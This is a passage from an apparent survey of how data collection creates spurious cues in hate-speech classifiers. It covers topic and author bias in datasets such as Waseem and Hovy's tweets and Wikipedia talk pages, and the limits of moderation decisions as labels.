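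Another way to separate hate from forum identity is to compare comments within a single forum, where the forum's name cannot predict the label. De Gibert and colleagues did this for Stormfront, using their human labels. They scored each word by its PMI with the hateful sentences minus its PMI with the harmless ones. Words that compare people to animals or filth scored as the most hateful. Among the least hateful were "thread", "join" and "pm" ("private message"), which are about using a forum. The phrases "white power", "white nationalism" and "pro white" were also strongly associated with the harmless sentences. These phrases express a racist ideology, and a classifier trained to tell Stormfront from the rest of the internet would probably rank them among its best cues, but the Stormfront sentences that contained them usually did not attack anyone.

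The word "homosexuals" is not in itself an insult, but it scored 5.31 on the same measure, higher than several of the animal insults. People on Stormfront who mentioned gay people were mostly attacking them, so the word predicted hate about as well as an insult did.

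## Topics and authors that stand in for hate

A classifier can learn to predict hate from an unrelated subject, such as football. *Topic bias* is a link between a subject and the hateful label that exists only because of how researchers gathered the data. If football comes up far more often in the hateful examples than in the harmless ones, a mention of it becomes a sign of hate. Any subject other than editing an encyclopedia can also become a sign of hate if the harmless examples are mostly about editing one. *Author bias* is the same kind of link between particular authors and the label.

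In most of the studies below, people read and labelled the texts, so the artifacts entered when researchers chose which texts to collect. (Later steps can add artifacts too. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, describes a bias that came from anonymising the data.)

### How football became a sign of sexism

Waseem and Hovy built one of the most widely used hate-speech datasets for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). They first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms used about minorities, and noted which words and accounts recurred in hateful tweets. They then collected 136,052 tweets with 17 search terms, labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither, and had an outside annotator review the labels. One search term was "MKR", for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted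 sexist abuse. Most of the tweets labelled sexist relate to debates over an Australian TV show, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019).

Waseem and Hovy noticed this "sampling effect" themselves. They trained a classifier on short strings of letters, and "kat", the name of one of the contestants, was among its strongest cues for sexism.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found a bigger problem when they compared six human-labelled datasets. For three, the collectors started with a random sample and added texts likely to be abusive: Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle contest, tweets collected by Founta and colleagues, and a mixed collection by Razavi and colleagues. For the other three, the collectors chose subjects or search terms that attract abuse: a mixed collection by Warner and Hirschberg, Facebook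 posts collected by Kumar and colleagues, and tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy.

Abuse that contains no abusive words, such as a stereotype or a sarcastic remark, is hard for a classifier to detect. One would therefore expect lower scores on datasets with more of it, and five of the six roughly fit that pattern. The exception was the Waseem and Hovy data. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 51% of the abusive texts in the Warner data. Yet the same classifier scored 80.5 on the former and 71.8 on the latter. (These are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes.)

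The words with the highest PMI explain the good score. In the Founta tweets, the top ten are all insults, slurs and swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of the sexist tweets complained about women commentating on football, and the dataset had almost no harmless tweets about football to balance them.

Wiegand and colleagues then collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were. So even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet, at least 13 in 14 of its flags were wrong. This is strong, direct evidence of topic bias, because the new tweets came from the same platform as the training data and differed mainly in how they were chosen.

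Wiegand and colleagues also picked 25 topic words that they judged had nothing to do with abuse from the 100 words with the highest PMI. They removed these words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and trained and tested the classifier again on the same dataset. Its score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. This is still above its score on the Warner and Kumar data, so the classifier must have had other cues, but they expected to find more topic words further down the list. In a separate test, they removed the 17 search terms and the score fell to 76.3. That result is harder to interpret because the search terms included a racial slur and an insulting name for feminists, which are reasonable cues for hate.

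### Topic words and identity terms

Topic bias is easy to confuse with identity-term bias, in which a classifier treats the name of a social group as a sign of hate. Both make a classifier flag harmless text. But hate speech targets a group by definition, and people who attack a group often name it. "Muslim" would therefore probably correlate with the hateful label even in a random sample, while "football" would not.

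However, careless sampling can make identity-term bias much worse. In the Warner data, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive texts, which surely isn't true of the web as a whole. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words in that dataset because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar data, common Arabic personal names such as "Nahid" correlated strongly with abuse. An audit that checked only a list of identity terms would miss "CBS", "Hollywood" and the personal names, as well as "football".

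Newer models still have both problems. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested a classifier built on a large language model's numerical representations of text. The classifier tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people. It gave a sentence calling Jews stupid a hate score of 0.69, but only 0.41 when the sentence said "they" instead. That gap is partly justified, since insulting a named group is closer to hate speech than insulting an unspecified "they", but flagging harmless tweets about immigration is harder to defend.

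### Testing on other people's data

Wiegand and colleagues also trained a classifier on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. In the table, each row is a training set, and the bold figures are cross-validation scores within one dataset.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
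| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data had the largest drop, falling 22 points to an average of 58.4 on the other datasets. The other classifiers fell by 8 to 19 points. The Kaggle and Founta classifiers did nearly as well on each other's data as on their own, even though the Kaggle data came from Wikipedia and the Founta data from Twitter.

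The Kumar classifier does not fit the pattern well. Its score fell the least, although the collectors of its training data had also chosen Facebook pages on subjects that attract abuse. It also started from the lowest score, so it had less room to fall. Some of the drops also come from differences in what each team counted as abuse, which no choice of sample would remove. But Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, later found that training on combinations of datasets with better coverage of outside topics made hate-speech detection more reliable, as one would expect if narrow subject matter was part of the problem.

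### Sampling by topic within one source

The six datasets differ in both platform and sampling, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, repeated the comparison, applying both sampling methods to the same source. They used the Kaggle Wikipedia comments and 1.8 million comments from a platform called Civil Comments, with the datasets' existing abuse ratings. From each source they drew random samples of 20,000 comments, and samples of the same size made up of comments containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism".

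Abuse was harder to detect in the topic samples than in the random ones. The F1 score for the abusive class fell from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia and from 33.7 to 28.9 on Civil Comments. Razo and Kübler describe the difference as about 1%, far less than the 18 points between the extremes of the earlier study, but they seem to be referring to accuracy, which changes little when only a rare class is affected. Averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, as Wiegand and colleagues did, gives differences of 6.6 and 2.7 points. Razo and Kübler are still right that the source of the data mattered more than the sampling method. With random sampling, the same average is 81.4 for Wikipedia and 65.0 for Civil Comments.

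The abusive-class score also depended on the topic. For a sample of only Civil Comments that mentioned "Trump", it was 38.9, higher than for a random sample. A larger share of those comments was abusive (13.6%, compared with 8.1%), which gave the classifier more abusive examples to learn from.

This replication weakens the claim that topic sampling explains why some datasets are harder than others, but it provides much less evidence about false cues like "football". Razo and Kübler collected all kinds of comments containing their topic words, including harmless ones, so both classes covered the same subjects. Sampling by topic need not link the topic to the label if the sample contains enough harmless comments about it. "Football" became a false cue because nearly all the football tweets were sexist. Razo and Kübler also tested each classifier on comments sampled in the same way as its training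 data, so they could not measure how often it would flag harmless comments elsewhere.

### Chess comments

Chess commentary is a better-known example of harmless talk mistaken for hate, but it is weaker evidence of topic bias than it looks. In June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's popular chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within a day without explaining why. Radić suspected that phrases like "black against white" had triggered the block. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, had no access to YouTube's system, so they ran two other classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One was trained on tweets and the other on the Stormfront sentences of de Gibert and colleagues, both labelled by people.

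Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh read 1,000 of the flagged comments and found that 82.4% were harmless. One began "White's attack on Black is brutal." But the two classifiers had flagged only 1.25% and 0.43% of all the comments. When comments contain almost no hate, most flags will be false even if the classifier makes very few mistakes. The Twitter-trained classifier wrongly flagged about one chess comment in a hundred, whereas the classifier in the football test flagged 70 tweets in a hundred.

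Words such as "black", "white" and "attack" probably triggered the classifiers, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh say only that they "possibly" did, and did not test this by changing the words. In samples of 100 flagged comments from each classifier, 82 of the Stormfront classifier's flags were false, compared with 87 of the other's. This difference is too small to need much explanation, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that the Stormfront classifier did slightly better because its training data included racism in more contexts. Its harmless training sentences may also have helped, since they came from the same forum and often mentioned race.

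### When the harmless examples are about Wikipedia

An unusual negative class can harm a classifier as much as an unusual positive class. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, studied about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Ten crowd workers judged each comment, and the majority decided whether it was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. The sample combined random comments with comments by users Wikipedia had blocked.

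Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation to see what the comments were about. It treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, inferred from which words occur together and without the toxicity labels. The most coherent version had 20 topics, which they sorted by hand according to their most probable words. Two topics, with 26% of the comments, were general conversation. Seven, with 20%, involved profanity, personal attacks or identity groups. The other eleven, with 54%, were about Wikipedia business such as editing, sources, links and deletions.

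Only about 3% of the comments on Wikipedia business were toxic, compared with about 17% of the rest, so a classifier can learn that "article" and "edit" are signs of a harmless comment. That is true on Wikipedia, but the same imbalance also makes ordinary words count as signs of toxicity. In an extreme case, half of all the words in harmless comments would concern Wikipedia business, and toxic comments would never mention it. An everyday word like "weekend" would then make up half as large a share of the harmless text as of the toxic text, so a naive Bayes classifier would double the odds of "toxic" each time the word appeared. Five such words would multiply the odds by 32, enough to label a comment toxic despite starting odds of about one to nine.

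Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko saw this kind of error in BERT, a neural network, when they trained it only on comments about Wikipedia business and tested it on tweets. It flagged more of the offensive tweets than classifiers trained on the other topics did, but also far more of the harmless ones, because it classified text that did not resemble Wikipedia business as toxic.

They then trained BERT on the whole dataset and on two reduced versions. The table shows the share of tweets that each trained model classified correctly. The racist and sexist tweets come from Waseem and Hovy, and the others come from Founta and colleagues. People labelled all of them.

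| Test tweets | All training comments | Without harmless comments on Wikipedia business | Without any comments on Wikipedia business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Hateful | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sexist | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Racist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Harmless | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Removing the harmless comments about Wikipedia business improved the results in every row. Neither class balance nor dataset size can explain this. In separate tests, changing the balance always improved one class at the expense of the other, and tripling a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference. Within Wikipedia, the F1 score stayed at 0.97 for all three versions.

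The gains are small, and some may be due to chance differences between training runs. A classifier that misses 70% of sexist tweets is still not much use for finding sexism. The more useful result is that removing over half the dataset did not hurt performance on Wikipedia and had little effect on Twitter, apart from a small loss on racist tweets. Because the topic model needs no labels, researchers could remove such comments before paying anyone to read them.

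Matching the topics of the two classes does not always solve the problem. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) kept 5,147 German tweets that people had labelled offensive and gradually replaced the harmless tweets with others from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a general stream. They chose replacements with the same mix of topics as the originals. Nobody checked the replacements for offensiveness. They counted as harmless because of where they came from, so their label is platform-derived.

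The classifiers' performance scores rose as the share of replacements grew. Wich and colleagues call this trend misleading, because the replacement tweets were less like the offensive ones and so easier to tell apart. For example, the left-wing replacements never contained the German word for "chancellor", so a classifier trained on them treated the word as a sign of offence. Partly for that reason, it gave an offensiveness score of 0.96 to a harmless tweet about directly electing the chancellor. A classifier trained on the right-wing replacements gave the same tweet 0.10.

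### One author, 1,915 racist tweets

Waseem and Hovy reported that only nine users had written all 1,972 racist tweets in their dataset. Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account, "Vile Islam", had written 1,915 racist tweets, 99% of those in their copy of the data. The next most prolific account had written eight. Two other accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes a later download of the dataset that recovered about 10,000 tweets but only six racist ones, presumably because the "Vile Islam" account was gone.

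A classifier can learn to recognise a tweet's author without seeing usernames, by picking up the author's phrasing and favourite subjects. These predict the label for as long as the same author keeps appearing. Author bias and topic bias are therefore hard to separate, and here they may have had the same source. None of the 17 search terms refers to sport, but the account that posted the most "sexist" tweets was called "Yes You're Sexist". The name suggests that the account repeated other people's sexist remarks to expose them. If so, the dataset's football bias could largely result from which remarks that one account chose to repeat.

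Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated that a program that could only recognise the tweets of the top racist author and the top sexist author would reach an F1 score of 87 on this dataset. They then retrained two neural networks whose reported scores were above 90, with no author appearing in both the training and the test data. The F1 score for hateful tweets was 23.5 for one network and 6.7 for the other. Unrelated mistakes in the experiments explained part of the original scores, but with only those mistakes corrected, the networks still scored between 61 and 76 on the racist and sexist classes.

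Such a steep drop shows that little of what the networks had learned applied to other authors. New authors also write about new subjects, so the drop doesn't measure how much the networks relied on writing style.

Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another human-labelled dataset. They tested the retrained networks on a third dataset. The F1 score for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 for one network and 62 for the other. However, the retrained networks wrongly flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets. About 42% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 59. The average F1 score over both classes, which takes the false alarms into account, rose only from about 47 to 52 and 54.

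### From sampled tweets to whole forums

Forum-of-origin labels should be at least as prone to topic bias, because they count every comment from a hateful forum as hateful, even a harmless one about the forum's subject. The annotators of the Waseem and Hovy data, by contrast, could have labelled a harmless football tweet as harmless if the search had found one.

A small calculation shows what human labels would change. Suppose 30% of the comments in a hateful forum are about weight, compared with 1% of random comments from the rest of the platform, and a training set contains equal numbers of each. Of the comments about weight, 30/31, or 97%, will have the hateful label. Now suppose people read all the comments and find that half of those from the forum are hateful, whatever their subject, and none of the others are. Only 48% of the comments about weight are then labelled hateful. A classifier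 that flags every mention of weight is wrong 3% of the time by the forum labels and 52% of the time by the human ones, so only the human labels give it a strong reason to look for something better. (PMI would miss this difference. It is 0.95 bits in both cases, because the hateful class as a whole shrinks by the same factor.)

It is unclear how much a real classifier depends on the subject. When Tran and Ostendorf identified forums by topic, their accuracy fell from 71% for whole discussions to 28% for one user's comments. A single comment gives even less evidence of its forum's usual subjects. The support-forum tests also showed that a classifier can use features other than the subject. Random Reddit comments make a more varied negative class than Wikipedia's talk pages. Using a support forum as the only source of harmless examples could recreate the Wikipedia problem, because a classifier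 might learn to label anything unlike a dieter's progress report as hateful.

Author bias is probably milder in a forum as large as r/fatpeoplehate, where no single member could dominate as "Vile Islam" dominated the racist tweets. But members who wrote nowhere else appear only in the hateful class, and ordinary cross-validation puts their comments in both the training and the test data. A classifier that recognises a member's phrasing can therefore be scored as correct for labelling a comment hateful, even when the comment contains no hate.

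The 70% figure for football tweets can't be applied to classifiers trained on forum data. The nearest equivalent would be the share of r/loseit comments that such a classifier flags, which Saleem and colleagues did not measure.

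## Moderation decisions as labels

Moderation labels avoid one weakness of forum-of-origin labels. Removed comments and those left up can come from the same forum, so the forum's name and running jokes don't predict the label. But a removal alone doesn't show why the comment was removed. Moderators delete spam, spoilers and complaints about moderators as well as hate, and some hate stays up because no moderator sees it or because no local rule forbids it.

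### From a posted comment to a label

On Reddit, the word filter Automod checks a new comment first and may remove it immediately. Some subreddits also remove comments from accounts that are new or have poor reputation scores. If the comment gets through, other users may report it, and a volunteer moderator may then approve or remove it. Moderators can also remove a whole thread, including every comment in it. A comment that nobody reports and no moderator notices stays up.

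Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, used Reddit's moderation decisions as labels. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they saved public comments as users posted them and looked up each one again 24 hours later. Reddit replaces the text of a comment with "removed" if a moderator or filter took it down, and with "deleted" if the author did. They found 4,605,947 removed comments and labeled the comments that were still up as not removed.

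More than a million of the removed comments (23%) were replies to other removed comments. Moderators had told the researchers that they often remove such replies only because of the parent comment, so the researchers discarded them. This filter would miss comments that moderators remove in bulk along with a post. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied the moderation logs of 24 subreddits and found that almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review, so the text of those comments may have nothing to do with their labels.

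A classifier trained on removals made by keyword filters can relearn the filters' word lists. Automated accounts performed 44% of the 4.3 million actions in those logs. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its subreddit had banned transgender topics and the letters "tren" were on the filter's list. Another removed a remark about body fat because the writer jokingly called himself a "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. Human moderators restored that comment, but in political subreddits they rarely restored comments like one whose writer had called himself an idiot.

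In an invented example, a filter removes 1,000 comments containing a certain word, and only 200 of them break a rule. The moderators have time to review half, and they restore the 400 harmless comments they find. The label "removed" then applies to 600 comments, only 200 of which broke a rule. A classifier trained on these labels will associate the word with removal mainly because the filter removed comments containing it, and this association will raise the classifier's score on a test that uses labels from the same subreddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could not separate removals by Automod from removals by people. Now that some subreddits let a language model remove comments, future labels may partly record another classifier's output. Alipour and colleagues excluded data from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to avoid shifts of this kind.

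Some comments left up are also mislabeled. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that moderators do not see every comment, so some violations end up among the negative examples. These errors are probably not random, which makes them matter more. A filter catches hateful comments that contain listed words, but coded or sarcastic hate is removed only if someone notices or reports it. The classifier may therefore learn to flag listed insults and accept contempt expressed in polite words.

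### What moderators forbid

After discarding non-English subreddits and those with few removals, Chandrasekharan and colleagues had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. They trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. The classifiers' mean F1 score in ten-fold cross-validation was 71.4%. A program that flagged every comment would score 66.7% on such balanced data, so the classifiers predicted removals only moderately well.

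*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) used 100 classifiers to predict whether each classifier's subreddit would remove each of 2.8 million comments. A topic model sorted the comments that at least 85 classifiers predicted would be removed into ten topics, and three annotators read ten comments from each topic to identify the norm they broke. The paper lists eight of these "macro norms". Two are plainly about hate, one covering racist or homophobic hate speech and the other misogynistic slurs. The rest cover personal attacks, name-calling, links to pornography, attacks on Reddit or its subreddits, criticism of moderators, and views about Donald Trump. Subreddits differ in whether they remove comments for or against Trump.

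Many norms are more local. r/AskScience removes explanations of new discoveries that rely on high-school science, and some groups of subreddits remove comments that only say thank you. Training on those thank-you removals would teach a classifier to associate gratitude with violations. Hateful comments that moderators leave up are a worse problem for detecting hate. Hostility towards immigrants and mockery of religion or nationality broke the norms of only some groups of subreddits, so elsewhere such comments can count as negative examples. Moderation labels also reflect the moderators' views. For example, r/fatpeoplehate forbade sympathy for fat people, so a comment could have been removed there for being kind.

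The labels would be much more useful with reasons attached, but reasons are scarce. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in Alipour and colleagues' logs had an interpretable reason. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert had no reasons at all for the Reddit removals, so they used the topic model to assign about 40,000 of the comments to the eight norms, taking the 5,000 that best fitted each topic. This takes little work, but assigning a comment to the topic for racist or homophobic hate speech shows only that it shares that topic's vocabulary, not that a person read it and found it hateful.

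Some news sites record why a comment was blocked. The Croatian newspaper 24sata notes which of nine kinds of rule the comment broke, so a researcher could separate hate speech from advertising. *Datasets of Slovene and Croatian Moderated News Comments* (Ljubešić, Erjavec and Fišer, 2018) describes an earlier dataset from 24sata and a Slovene broadcaster, for which people annotated deleted comments by hand to find out what kinds of content moderators had removed.

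### Rejected comments on news sites

News sites have supplied the largest collections of moderation labels. Most figures in the table come from a survey of datasets in *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021).

| Site | Language | Comments | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24sata | Croatian | 21.5 million | 2.1% |
| Večernji | Croatian | 9.6 million | 4.6% |
| A large German newspaper | German | 256,173 | 6.6% |
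| MMC RTV | Slovene | 7.6 million | 8.3% |
| Ekspress | Estonian | 31.5 million | 8.9% |
| Gazzetta | Greek | 1.45 million | 34% |

The share of rejected comments on Gazzetta, a Greek sports site, is sixteen times that on 24sata, a Croatian newspaper. Gazzetta's commenters may well be ruder, but a gap that large suggests that the sites also apply very different standards.

*Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) describes how Gazzetta produced its labels. Two full-time moderators, with occasional help from journalists, moderated the 1.45 million comments over about 21 months, or about 2,250 comments a day. Even if both moderators worked eight hours a day, seven days a week, they had less than half a minute per comment. Gazzetta sometimes told them to be stricter, for example during violent events.

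Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five annotators rejudge 1,500 of the test comments to see how the classifier would perform in normal conditions. The share rejected fell from 29% to 22%, so at least about a quarter of the original rejections were reversed. The researchers attribute the fall to periods when moderators were stricter than usual. But the annotators may have been more lenient than the moderators, and any two annotators disagreed on about 19% of the comments. Either way, the same comment could get a different label depending on the week and who judged it.

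What a site rejects also depends on the subject. *Not All Comments are Equal*, a study of a Croatian newspaper, found that the content of blocked comments varied between sections and that adding topic information to a classifier improved its predictions. The improvement may arise because subjects such as politics and sport attract different kinds of abuse, but the classifier could also gain by learning that moderators are stricter about some subjects. A better score does not distinguish between these explanations.

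### When the author is part of the label

The same Greek team tested whether knowing who wrote a comment helps to predict its fate. In *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings* (2017), they gave every author with more than ten training comments an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the classifier adjusts during training. The estimated probability that moderators reject comment c by author u is

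P(reject | c) = σ(W_p h + W_v v_u + b),

where h is the network's summary of the text, v_u is the author's embedding, and W_p, W_v and b are weights learned in training. The function σ converts the total into a probability. The author's term adds the same amount to the total for every comment that person writes, whatever it says.

AUC is the percentage chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen rejected comment higher than a randomly chosen accepted one, so guessing gives 50. The classifier's AUC was 79.24 from the text alone and 80.71 with author embeddings. Replacing each embedding with a single number per author gave 80.53, so most of the gain came from learning how often moderators had rejected each author's comments. The author's past rejection rate, with no text, gave 68.57.

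One test comment consisted only of "Ooooh, down to Pireaus...", the start of an abusive slogan. The text-only classifier gave it a rejection probability of 0.34, and the classifier with author embeddings raised this to 0.72 because moderators had often rejected the commenter's posts. The moderator had rejected this one too, but the increase was not based on the slogan, and the embeddings would also have raised the score of a harmless remark by the same person.

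In the Twitter data, author bias arose by accident from how researchers gathered the tweets. On a moderated site, the author's record may contribute to the label, because moderators know which accounts to watch. The record is then a legitimate feature for predicting the moderator's decision but a spurious one for detecting hate, since the same words are equally hateful whatever the author's record.

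The gain of 1.5 points is small, but the text-only classifier may still have used authorship. About 87% of the test comments came from people with more than ten comments in the training data. The network could have learned some of their phrasing habits without seeing their names, as classifiers apparently did on Twitter.

### Labels that go out of date

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 comments posted on a large German newspaper's website between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850. This dataset should therefore contain fewer unreviewed violations than the Reddit ones.

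One study tested classifiers on comments from the last eight months of its data, November 2019 to June 2020. A classifier trained on comments from the whole period, as in the usual random split, had an F1 score of 0.632. Another, trained on the same number of comments from before the test period, scored 0.590, and its monthly score fell from 0.655 in the first test month to 0.473 in the last. In a separate test on four-month blocks of comments, training on an earlier block and testing on a later one lowered the score by as much as 0.31, while training on a later block and testing on an earlier one lowered it little or not at all.

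The most obvious cause is the pandemic. "Corona", which did not occur in the older training data, appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020. This is largely a change of domain rather than an artifact. However, the score of the classifier trained on the whole period also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572, perhaps because two thirds of its training comments came from the older months. Justen and colleagues also point out that moderators' standards can change when a new law arrives or a manager raises the threshold. They think changes in language are the likelier cause here, but the scores can't separate the two explanations.

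Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues, in *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources*, had similar trouble with Croatian and Estonian comments. Their classifiers performed worse than they had expected from work on offensive language in other languages, and the classifiers transferred poorly from one year to another.

### Moderators and crowd workers on the same comments

The most direct way to find out what moderation labels measure is to have other people judge the same comments. Assenmacher and colleagues did this with 85,000 short comments from the *Rheinische Post*, a German newspaper. They took all 7,141 comments of up to 500 characters that moderators had blocked, and a random sample of the published ones. Five crowd workers judged each comment as fit or unfit to publish, and gave a reason for unfit ones, such as racism, insults or advertising.

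| Crowd workers who would reject the comment | Comments | Blocked by moderators | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56,167 | 2,507 | 4% |
| One or two | 24,317 | 3,118 | 13% |
| Three or four | 4,097 | 1,305 | 32% |
| All five | 419 | 211 | 50% |

The moderators' and workers' judgements are only loosely related. All five workers found nothing to reject in 35% of the blocked comments, and a majority would have rejected only 21%. Moderators had published 3,000 of the 4,516 comments that a majority of workers would have rejected, including half of those that all five would have rejected. On the site itself, moderators would have blocked a smaller share of such comments, because the sample includes only some of the published comments.

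The moderators may have been right in some of these cases. The workers agreed poorly with one another, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Moderators may also know the account, and they enforce house rules, such as one against asking why a comment was blocked. Both groups were deciding whether to publish a comment, which is a broader question than whether it is hateful. Still, the large number of blocked comments that looked harmless to five separate readers is a concern for anyone who wants labels for hate.

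A classifier based on BERT predicted the crowd's majority decisions better than the moderators' decisions, with AUCs of 0.914 and 0.791 respectively (guessing gives 0.5). Assenmacher and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly, because the sets of comments labelled abusive are different and a crowd majority may pick out the obvious cases. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that moderators use information that is not in the text. All of these classifiers, including those trained on crowd labels, did poorly on comments from an Austrian newspaper, where the best reported score was 0.65.

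### How often moderators disagree

Moderators also disagree with one another. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) cites two earlier studies in which moderators reviewed old comments from large discussion subreddits. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. Disagreement between these judgements and the comments' original outcomes was 26% and 28%. Because one person normally decides each case, most such disagreements don't appear in the labels.

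Alipour and colleagues studied disagreements between moderators that were recorded in moderation logs. The logs cover five years and 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them, many of them political or controversial. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite decisions on it. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all approvals and removals, which they describe as one case in seven. But the share of comments in dispute is lower, at most about 8%, because each disputed case involves at least two actions. The recorded share is a minimum for real disagreement, since a dispute can arise only if a second moderator looks at the comment.

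Many disputes are cases of human moderators correcting automated filters. In 93% of the cases where an automated account acted first and a person acted last, a removal was followed directly by a human approval. It is unclear how much of the total this explains, because two of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that such sequences make up 87% of disputes, but also that only 46% of disputed actions belong to cases involving any automated account.

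The subjects of the disputes matter more for hate-speech classifiers. Among comments with a stated reason, hate speech made up about 9% of the disputed cases, harassment 7%, trolling almost 10%, and *brigading*, in which users of one subreddit descend on another, 8%. All of these had a larger share of the disputed cases than of the undisputed ones. Moderators seldom argued about formatting rules or spam. Removal labels are thus most consistent where they have least to do with hate. (In political subreddits hate speech was a less common subject of dispute, though Alipour and colleagues found blunt keyword filters there that nobody bothered to correct.)

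They also gave six language models the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether moderators had ultimately approved or removed each of 24,000 comments. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had an F1 score, averaged over the two outcomes, of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 where human moderators had disagreed. Guessing would give about 0.50. The model scored 0.59 where people had overruled a filter, so the filters' mistakes were often fairly clear from the text. It scored at most 0.51 on undisputed cases involving automated accounts.

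None of these six was a leading model by late 2026, and stronger models would probably do better. But some of the errors aren't due to the model, because no reader could tell from a comment's text that the account was two days old or that a moderator had cleared the whole thread.

### Banned forums as labels

A researcher can also treat Reddit's ban on a subreddit as a label for everything posted there. This is a forum-of-origin label, except that Reddit picks the forum instead of the researcher. Like other forum-of-origin labels, it mislabels ordinary chatter, and it adds uncertainty about why Reddit acted.

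For *The Peripatetic Hater* (2024), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues gathered lists of hateful and banned subreddits from earlier studies and from a forum that campaigns against hate on Reddit. Many banned subreddits could have had nothing to do with hate, such as those about black markets, so one of the researchers read ten random comments and ten random posts from each subreddit and dropped the subreddits that were clearly unrelated to hate. After the team also excluded subreddits with fewer than 1,000 users, 168 remained.

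Twenty items are enough to recognise a forum about buying drugs, but they are less useful for judging a political forum with an occasional racist thread. A rule that drops only clearly unrelated forums would tend to keep the political one. Hickey and colleagues identified hateful posts using a classifier trained on human-annotated posts, rather than relying on the ban, and compared its results with human judgements in 25 of the subreddits.

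The absence of a ban is even weaker evidence. Reddit tolerated some hateful forums for years, so a researcher who collected unbanned forums as non-hateful examples the month before a ban would have included the same comments that would count as hateful examples after it.

### When the site's own decisions are the target

Much of this criticism is weaker if a newspaper wants a program to predict its own moderators' decisions, because those decisions are then the correct labels by definition. It doesn't matter whether a rejected comment was hateful, off-topic or an advertisement, because the newspaper wants to stop all three. The commenter's record is then a reasonable input, and the labels require no extra annotation because the moderators produce them as part of their job.

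Pavlopoulos and colleagues designed a system that accepts comments with a low estimated probability of rejection, rejects those with a high one, and sends the rest to a moderator. Moderators found it confusing to set the two thresholds, so they instead specify the share of comments they can check, such as 20%, and the system finds thresholds to match. It gives more weight to avoiding wrongly accepted comments because these worry moderators most.

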